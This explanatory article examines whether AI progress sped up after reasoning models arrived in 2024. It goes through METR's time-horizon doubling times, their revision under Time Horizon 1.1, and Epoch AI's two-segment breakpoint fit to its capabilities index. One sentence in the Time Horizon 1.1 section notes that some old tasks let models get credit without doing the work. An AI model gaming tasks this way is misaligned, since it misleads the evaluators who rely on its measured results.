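# Did AI progress speed up when reasoning models arrived? The trend-break analyses

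## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Trend-break analyses of AI progress test whether the capabilities of the leading AI systems have grown faster since 2024 than before. The question arose when reasoning models, a new kind of language model, reached the public in September 2024, at about the time several measures of capability seemed to start rising faster. Two organisations do most of the measuring: METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in the field. Forecasters rely on their results because most AI forecasts extend a past trend, and the forecasts differ greatly depending on which period they extend.

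Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. A benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of that range, because a weak model and a hopeless one both get 0%, and a good model and a superb one both get close to 100%. Models pass through the middle quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the usable life of most benchmarks at years or even months, and Epoch AI puts it at one to three years. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, reported that two standard mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, no longer separated the best models.

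Three mathematics benchmarks of rising difficulty show how this affects a trend. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for a hard American high-school contest, and FrontierMath contains problems that range up to research level. The scores come from one of Epoch AI's listings. The last column gives Epoch's combined capability index, which puts all the models on one scale.

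| Model | Release | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 17% | – | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – | 125.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | – | 6% | 0% | 129.0 |
| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% | 136.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% | 140.5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% | 149.6 |

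The mock AIME score rose by 5 percentage points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 30 from o1-mini to o3-mini, although the models in each pair are between three and four points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From o3-mini to GPT-5, the ECI rose by nine points, but the mock AIME score rose by only 14 percentage points. On the mock AIME alone, progress would appear to stagnate, surge in late 2024, and then slow down. Much of this pattern arises because benchmark scores rise slowly near their floor and ceiling and faster in between. Testing for a real change of pace requires a scale that spans many generations of models. The two most widely used are METR's time horizon and the ECI.

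### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. OpenAI found that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 AIME math contest, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and its reasoning model o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem.

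OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, along with o1-mini, a smaller model at a fifth of the price (OpenAI, 2024). An expanded o1 followed on 5 December (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). Other developers adopted the method within months, and from 2025 most frontier models were reasoning models. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that these models were "a recent development with uncertain implications" when the 2025 report came out, but had become "background infrastructure" by its first update.

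The category of "reasoning models" is not sharply defined. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that several things changed over the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning and spent more computing power on each answer, and their models began to produce reasoning text. A date in late 2024 therefore marks the arrival of several methods together.

### The time horizon

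METR measures what a model can do by how long the same work takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours.

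METR got most of these durations by timing people. It paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the longer tasks, had its own staff do the very short ones, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It had to estimate the durations of some tasks, especially the long ones. In the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those.

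Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

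Kwa and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two figures imply a β close to 1, so the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The model would complete about half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works; AI agents usually finish much sooner. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because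 its task set has too few tasks long enough to defeat the newest models.

### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

Horizons range from a few seconds for the models of 2019 to many hours for those of 2026. On an ordinary axis, everything before 2024 would look flat, and steady exponential growth would look like a sudden take-off. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line, and a real speed-up appears as an upward bend. Kwa and colleagues therefore regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. METR found that, for models up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

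The slope of the line gives the doubling time, and a doubling time of d days converts to a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d). METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019 means 1.86 doublings a year, or 3.6-fold growth. Its doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 means 4.1 doublings a year, or about 17-fold growth.

The way such a difference is stated can exaggerate or hide it. With a doubling time of 89 days instead of 196, the slope on the logarithmic axis is 2.2 times as steep, the yearly growth factor is nearly five times as large, and the horizon grows nearly 300-fold in two years instead of about 13-fold. Trend-break analyses usually quote the slope ratio, and "twice as fast" in them normally means twice the slope.

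### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many existing benchmarks. Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should move from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the formula includes the slope,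 it treats both changes as the same ten-point gain in capability.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. No model has to be tested on every benchmark. In the table above, Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common, but GPT-4 shares one with each of them, and many such links connect the whole set. Ho and colleagues first did this by least squares with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the method changed on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The current fit, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, covers 59 benchmarks and yields scores for 264 models.

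The formula does not determine the units of the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the units are arbitrary, "eight points a year" has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only relative changes in the trend's slope indicate faster or slower progress. Scores also change when new data enter the fit. For example, OpenAI's o3 is at 144 in one of Epoch AI's listings and at 147 in another.

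The index estimates capabilities without using release dates, which is its best feature for a test of acceleration. Neither a straight trend nor a bend is built in by assumption. Critics of such scales doubt that ten points at the bottom represent as much progress as ten at the top. Epoch AI says only that the two should be equally impressive "in theory".

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the ECI was new, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence than it used to be, because METR's time horizons are now among the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI. METR's scale starts with GPT-2 in 2019, while the ECI leaves out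 models from before 2023 because they have too few scores. The ECI therefore provides a much shorter baseline for judging whether progress has sped up.

### Which models count as the frontier

Both organisations normally fit their trends only to frontier models, which the standard rule defines as models that scored higher on the measure than every model released before them. Developers also release many small, cheap models that nobody intended as the best available, and including these would obscure the trend. When o1-mini appeared, it had the highest ECI of 71 models, so it qualified despite the "mini" in its name. Epoch AI's *o1-mini* page now gives it 135 points, against 173 for the best model on the index.

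Counting only models that set a record leaves few data points. METR's revised data set of January 2026 contained 14 models, 11 of them at the frontier. Records can also be far apart. In Epoch AI's listing, no model passes the March 2023 version of GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. Because setting a record is partly luck, a model whose score overstates its ability can enter the series and may keep out the next model, even if that one is equally good.

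If developers start releasing small improvements every few weeks instead of saving them up, the recent part of the series will contain more points, which can also be mistaken for faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated its 2026 analysis with three other versions of the data. The first used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second assigned each day the best score so far, and the third drew straight lines between successive records to give each day a value. The broad conclusions held in all three.

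### What can look like a speed-up

A run of high recent scores can come about in several ways, which have different implications for future progress. In a level shift, the trend jumps once and then continues at its old rate. If a new training method quadrupled the time horizon and horizons kept doubling every 196 days, every later milestone would arrive 392 days early, but the lead would not grow. In a sharp change of slope, progress is faster from some breakpoint on, so the lead over the old trend keeps widening, even without an initial jump. Epoch AI placed a breakpoint of this kind in April 2024, some months before o1-preview.

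In a short series, a one-time jump is easy to mistake for a new slope. If the same fourfold jump comes in the middle of two years of otherwise steady growth, the steady growth contributes 3.7 doublings and the jump adds two. Anyone who compares only the first and last points will find 5.7 doublings in 730 days, or one every 128 days, and will report a faster rate, though the rate was the same before and after the jump. To tell a jump from a new slope, an analyst needs enough models before and after the break to fit a separate trend to each period.

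Progress may also speed up gradually, with no single date when the rate changed. A breakpoint fitted to such a trend falls somewhere in the middle of the speedup, and its date means little. The forecasts also differ, because a trend with a breakpoint continues at its new constant rate, while a gradual speedup keeps making progress faster. Ho and colleagues concede that their method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

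Finally, the upturn may be noise around an unchanged trend. Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, a range of two doublings, or more than a year of progress at the long-run rate. Part of the error is common to all models, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it. The rest of the error varies by model, and in a series of a dozen models, two or three chance overestimates near the end can steepen the fitted trend. When Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above the long-run trend. The gap remained after several changes of method, but they still judged it "difficult to distinguish from noise".

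## METR's time horizons and the shorter doubling time

METR first estimated the doubling time in March 2025, in the paper that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) later revised as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested 11 frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, with one of about an hour. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR has since published doubling times of 165, 131, 109 and 89 days. All four come from fits that leave out the older models, and part of the fall comes from a change in the tasks.

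### Where the seven-month trend comes from

Kwa and colleagues began with a much shorter series. They used 97 software tasks from HCAST, which take humans between one minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. On these tasks, the horizon of models released since 2023 doubled about every six months. When the researchers dropped the two models from 2023 and kept only those from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. They judged that no extrapolation from such unstable results would be robust.

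To get a steadier trend, METR extended the series back to 2019. The existing tasks were too hard for older models. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 solved about 1%. METR therefore wrote 66 one-step tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. A typical task is completing a single word of code. GPT-2 solved 40% of them, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%.

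The early and late parts of the trend depend on different kinds of task. The horizons of the three oldest models come almost entirely from the one-step tasks. From GPT-4 onwards, every model that took those tasks solved at least 97% of them, so differences among newer models come from HCAST and RE-Bench. There is also a gap in length between the one-step tasks, which mostly take between two and 15 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, which mostly take more than four minutes. Success rates drop abruptly from one set to the other. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes lies at the edge of this gap. Comparisons of progress before and after GPT-4 therefore divide the trend at a model whose horizon METR could not measure well.

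### Six models since 2024

The remark that progress might have been faster in 2024 and 2025 was based on six frontier models. The revised paper added a seventh, o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025. Its horizon of 110 minutes was clearly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If the old trend had continued, a model would be that far off the line about six times in a thousand. This is good evidence that o3 was unusually capable for its date, but weaker evidence that the slope had changed, since a one-time jump would also have put o3 above the line.

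Estimates of the doubling time for this short period were unstable. The estimate based on the 2024 models was about three months in the exploratory work, but 143 days in the revised paper, which used all three sets of tasks. Adding the 2025 models gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 onwards. Kwa and colleagues said they were much less confident in the recent trend than in the long one.

They checked the long trend thoroughly. Measured at an 80% chance of success instead of 50%, horizons were four to six times shorter, but they doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days instead of 207 in the revised data. The team also repeated the analysis

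- with only the people whose ability they trusted most,
- with the fastest or the slowest human time for each task,
- without RE-Bench,
- with other weights for groups of similar tasks, and
- with estimated training dates in place of release dates.

METR also looked at "messy" tasks, which have features of real work such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on these tasks than their length would predict, but improved just as fast as on tidier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

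One check gave a much faster trend: on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs from open-source projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. The human times for that benchmark are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When METR paid people without that background to do four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks would make weak models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's own tasks. o1, released at the end of that year, had horizons of 51 minutes and 39 minutes respectively.

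Most of these checks tested the seven-month figure. They show that it does not depend on a particular weighting or set of human timings, but they do not settle whether the slope changed in 2024. Kwa and colleagues left a formal test for a change in slope to future work, and other analysts have since run such tests on METR's data.

Kwa and colleagues illustrated what this means for forecasts with a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which is eight doublings above o1's 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, that takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later. Using the long trend, their central estimate for reaching the one-month horizon was late 2029. Using the trend since 2024, they put about half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

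### Time Horizon 1.1

The biggest change to the series came on 29 January 2026 with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 old ones, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also corrected the descriptions or human times of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had been confusing or had let models get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

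METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR also moved its tests to new software, which it considers a minor cause of the changed results. The doubling times below are in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models in the fit | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
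|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| From 2023 on | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 on | 109 | 89 |

In each column, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates. Changing the tasks shortened both recent doubling times by about a fifth but barely changed the long-run one. For models from 2023 on, the trend became 26% steeper.

That steepening cannot come from new progress, because the two fits cover the same years and mostly the same models. The difference comes from the tasks used to measure those models. The next table gives some of the horizons in minutes.

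| Model | Release | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, and both changes make the trend line steeper. The lower estimates for older models can matter more. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. About four-fifths of that extra growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which was almost three years old when METR revised its score.

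The trend from 2024 on also became steeper, which the two versions of GPT-4 cannot explain because they came out in 2023. The higher estimates for o3 and GPT-5 account for part of the change. A lower estimate for GPT-4o, one of the early models in that period, probably contributed too. Its estimated horizon was about nine minutes on the old tasks and about five on the new ones.

METR believes that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and therefore give a slightly different trend. It regards the new suite as better overall, and with twice as many long tasks, the suite measures the newest models more precisely. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had no fixed rule for selecting tasks, so neither 165 nor 131 days can be treated as the true doubling time. A reasonable change of tasks was enough to move the estimate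 by 34 days.

A few tasks can also greatly change the estimated horizon of a single model. METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours on the full suite but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. If horizons double every 89 days, the gap between the two estimates equals about two months of progress.

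### Why the long-run figure stayed the same

The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 to 197 days largely because METR did not measure the oldest models again. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools, so for the second fit METR combined their old horizons with new ones for later models. Both fits therefore use the same values for these three early models.

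The early models also strongly influence the slope. In a straight-line fit, points far from the average date affect the slope most, while points near it mainly move the whole line up or down. GPT-2 is years away from most of the other models, and both versions of GPT-4 are fairly close to the average date, so halving GPT-4's time horizon has little effect on the long-run slope. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by 11% also has little effect, because it adds only 0.15 doublings to the 13 that separate it from GPT-2.

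The revision did change the shape of the series, lowering the middle while leaving both ends nearly fixed. The points now curve below a straight line, as they would if progress had accelerated. METR noted that the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one. The average pace over the whole period can therefore stay the same while the early part becomes slower and the late part faster, and here some of the difference between the two parts comes from the new tasks.

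### What the confidence intervals cover

METR gets its intervals by repeating the calculation on randomly resampled data, which Kwa and colleagues did 10,000 times. Each time, they drew groups of similar tasks at random, so that some groups appeared more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks from those groups and attempts from those tasks, and refit the horizons and the trend. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

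The interval of 107 to 161 days shows how much the doubling time might vary with different tasks and different luck on individual attempts. Changing the tasks had a large effect by that standard. The new figure of 131 days is barely inside the old interval, which begins at 129, even though that interval allows for a completely new set of tasks and the two suites share 155 tasks.

However, every round uses the same models, so the interval leaves out the chance involved in which models developers released, when they released them, and which ones METR tested. METR does not test every model, and its public page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The revised data set has only 11 frontier models, down from 17, so one missing model could noticeably change the recent slope.

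Kwa and colleagues varied the choice of models when they tested their forecasts, but the tasks and attempts caused most of the uncertainty in the long trend. The choice of models should matter more in a short series, because each model has more influence, but METR gave no interval for its shortest doubling time, which was 89 days for the trend since 2024.

The intervals also leave out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. These errors seem to have had little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain human times and accounted for failed human attempts. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons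 changed much more. One possible bias remained untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for long tasks would be too short, which would hide some of the growth.

### Comparing periods that do not overlap

The interval for models from 2023 on ends at 161 days, well below the long-run figure of 197, but this gap doesn't prove that the trend broke. The long-run fit also includes the models from 2023 on, so if progress did speed up, the comparison understates the change. And because the two fits share most of their models, their errors are related, so checking whether one interval contains the other estimate is not a valid test of the difference between them.

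A fair comparison needs separate periods, and the simplest one uses three models from Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in 713 days, or one doubling every 174 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which adds 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. The time horizon therefore doubled about 1.5 times as fast in the later period.

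The result depends on where the series is divided and which tasks are used. The next table adds a comparison that starts with GPT-2 and divides the series at GPT-4. It gives doubling times in days, calculated from METR's time horizons for the first and last model in each period.

| Period | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 203 | 222 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 | 151 |
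| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 211 | 174 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 115 | 113 |

The effect of the new tasks on the measured speed-up depends on where the trend is split. When it is split at GPT-4, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one rises from about 1.2 to 1.5. When the trend starts at GPT-4 and is split at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Both changes occur because the new tasks lower the time-horizon estimate for GPT-4, which makes the estimated growth slower before that model and faster after it.

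The top two rows also show that comparing recent growth with an average that includes it understates the speedup. On the new tasks, the doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 is 187 days. Growth since GPT-4 is about 1.2 times as fast as the average over that whole period, but about 1.5 times as fast as growth before GPT-4.

Each of these ratios relies on estimates for single models, and errors in those estimates could account for the ratios. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon were 92 minutes and the other two estimates were correct, horizons would have doubled steadily every 151 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. An error of that size is less likely than the interval suggests, because errors common to all models cancel out in a ratio. Still, three models are too few to establish a break. They also can't tie one to reasoning models,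 because o1-preview was available for more than five months of the period before Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 89-day figure also depends on the choice of starting date. On the new tasks, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, so the frontier on METR's scale hardly moved between them. A fit that begins in 2024 leaves out this flat stretch and keeps the growth that followed. That is the right place to start if 2024 was a real turning point, but if developers simply released little of note in 2023 and then caught up, the fitted rate is faster only because of the delay. METR's doubling times by starting date cannot distinguish these two cases, because the analyst picks the date before fitting the line. In a break test, the analyst has to estimate the date from the data and correct for having searched for it.

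### The doubling time in late 2026

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which meant the January doubling times had been slightly too short. A larger update followed on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. The paper's full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

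Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Before this update, the doubling time on METR's chart was four months, according to Newsroom America. That agrees with the 131 days for models since 2023. It is much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper and longer than the three months METR found for models since 2024.

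## Epoch AI's breakpoint of April 2024

Each of METR's shorter doubling times depends on a starting date that an analyst picked in advance. Epoch AI researchers Yafah Edelman and Jaeho Lee instead estimated the date from the data in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published on 23 December 2025. They fitted a trend with a single bend to the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85. Ho and colleagues had earlier fitted one straight line to a similar frontier, with a slope of about 13 points a year when converted to the ECI's units. The evidence for a bend is how much better two line segments fit than one, and the estimated size of the speed-up depends on a handful of models from 2021 to 2023.

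### Seventeen record-setting models

The public index starts in 2023 and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. To get a longer baseline, Epoch AI went back to December 2021 and included older models with only three scores. Every model that reached the frontier still had at least four. Epoch AI went no further back because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores. Adding the older models barely changed the ranking of the others. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd.

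Of the 149 models in the extended data, 17 scored higher than every model before them. The last column below shows how far each one is from the fitted trend, in index points, calculated from the published scores and slopes.

| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | −1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | −1.1 |
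| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | +6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 | −0.9 |
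| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | −0.3 |

Only six of these models came out in the 28 months before the breakpoint, three of them within eight weeks of each other. Eleven came out in the 19 months after it.

### Fitting two segments

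The fitted trend has this form:

score = c + b₁ × min(t − T, 0) + b₂ × max(t − T, 0)

Here t is the release date in years, T is the breakpoint and c is the score at the breakpoint. Before T, the last term is zero and the trend rises at rate b₁. After T, the middle term is zero and the trend rises at rate b₂. Both segments meet at c, so the model could represent a one-off jump in capability only as a change of slope.

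Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of T, more than three for every day of the period, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates. For each T, it fitted c, b₁ and b₂ by least squares, then kept the T with the smallest sum of squared errors. At that date, the trend is at about 129.4 points.

The published version includes a correction to how Epoch AI fitted the two segments. Epoch AI had first shifted the second segment until it met the first, which does not give the best overall fit. After someone suggested fitting both at once, it switched to that method. The change moved the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and the breakpoint from 9 April to 8 April, and it did not affect the results for METR's data.

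A single straight line explains 94% of the variation in the scores, as it would for almost any series that rises this steadily, and adding the bend raises that only to 96.5%. The errors are more informative. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for about three-quarters of the total squared error, and every model after the bend is within 2.5 points of the trend. The later slope therefore describes its period well, but the earlier one averages a steep rise in early 2022 and a nearly flat stretch from March 2023.

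One of the 17 entries also looks wrong. The December data contain a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. Epoch AI's later data list two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from September 2024 with 132.7. The original analysis seems to have paired the September model's score with the May model's date. With the right date, that model would not have set a record, because o1-mini had already scored higher, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take its place with 130 points in June. If the breakpoint stays on 8 April, this correction makes the speed-up slightly larger, raising the slope ratio from 1.85 to about 2.0.

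### One line against two

A bent trend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can bend by zero. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. AIC and BIC do this by adding a penalty for each parameter to a measure of the remaining error:

AIC = n × ln(E/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(E/n) + k × ln n

E is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of data points (17) and k is the number of parameters. The straight line has two parameters (a level and a slope), and the bent trend has four (a level, two slopes and the date of the break). Epoch AI published the AIC and BIC values in the table, and the first two rows follow from them.

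| | One line | Two segments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 13.9 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| n × ln(E/n) | 44.8 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 5.2 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 3.4 |

The bend improves the error term by 9.2. AIC adds a penalty of 4 for the two extra parameters and BIC adds about 5.7 (2 × ln 17), so the model with the bend still scores better on both.

Halving the AIC difference of 5.2 and raising e to that power gives an evidence ratio of 13.5. The bent trend is therefore 13.5 times as likely as the other candidate to be the better approximation to the process that produced the scores. The same calculation with the unrounded BIC values gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. Neither figure is the odds that progress sped up, because both compare only these two shapes. Epoch AI left smooth curves, which could describe a gradual speed-up, to its later work.

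AIC also tends to choose models with too many parameters when there are few data points, and here there are only seventeen. The standard correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to each score, which is 0.9 for the straight line and 3.3 for the bent trend. This narrows the gap from 5.2 to 2.7 and reduces the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Under a stricter convention, which counts the size of the random scatter as another parameter, the ratio is only about 2. *A Kinetic Platform to Determine the Fate of Hydrogen Peroxide*, a study of bacterial chemistry that used the stricter convention, discarded a model only if the ratio against it was above 10. By that rule, the straight line would not be discarded.

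Even in the corrected ratio, the break date counts as an ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of possible dates makes it easier to find a bend where none exists.

### What the resampling covers

Epoch AI checked the result in two ways, both by repeating the analysis on randomly altered data. For the first check, it drew 2,000 random samples of 17 points, with replacement, from the 17 frontier points, so each sample left out six of the models on average. The two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

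This shows that the bend does not depend on any one model. However, it is a weak test of the choice of baseline, because about 99% of the draws include at least one of the four low-scoring models from before 2023.

For the second check, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data set, recalculating the frontier and refitting the trend each time. This gave the following 90% intervals.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
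|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The second method accounts for some of the luck in which models set records. For example, more than a third of the draws lack the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the best remaining model of that year is the June version, which scores four points lower. The two slope intervals do not overlap, which is fairly good evidence of a change within this data set.

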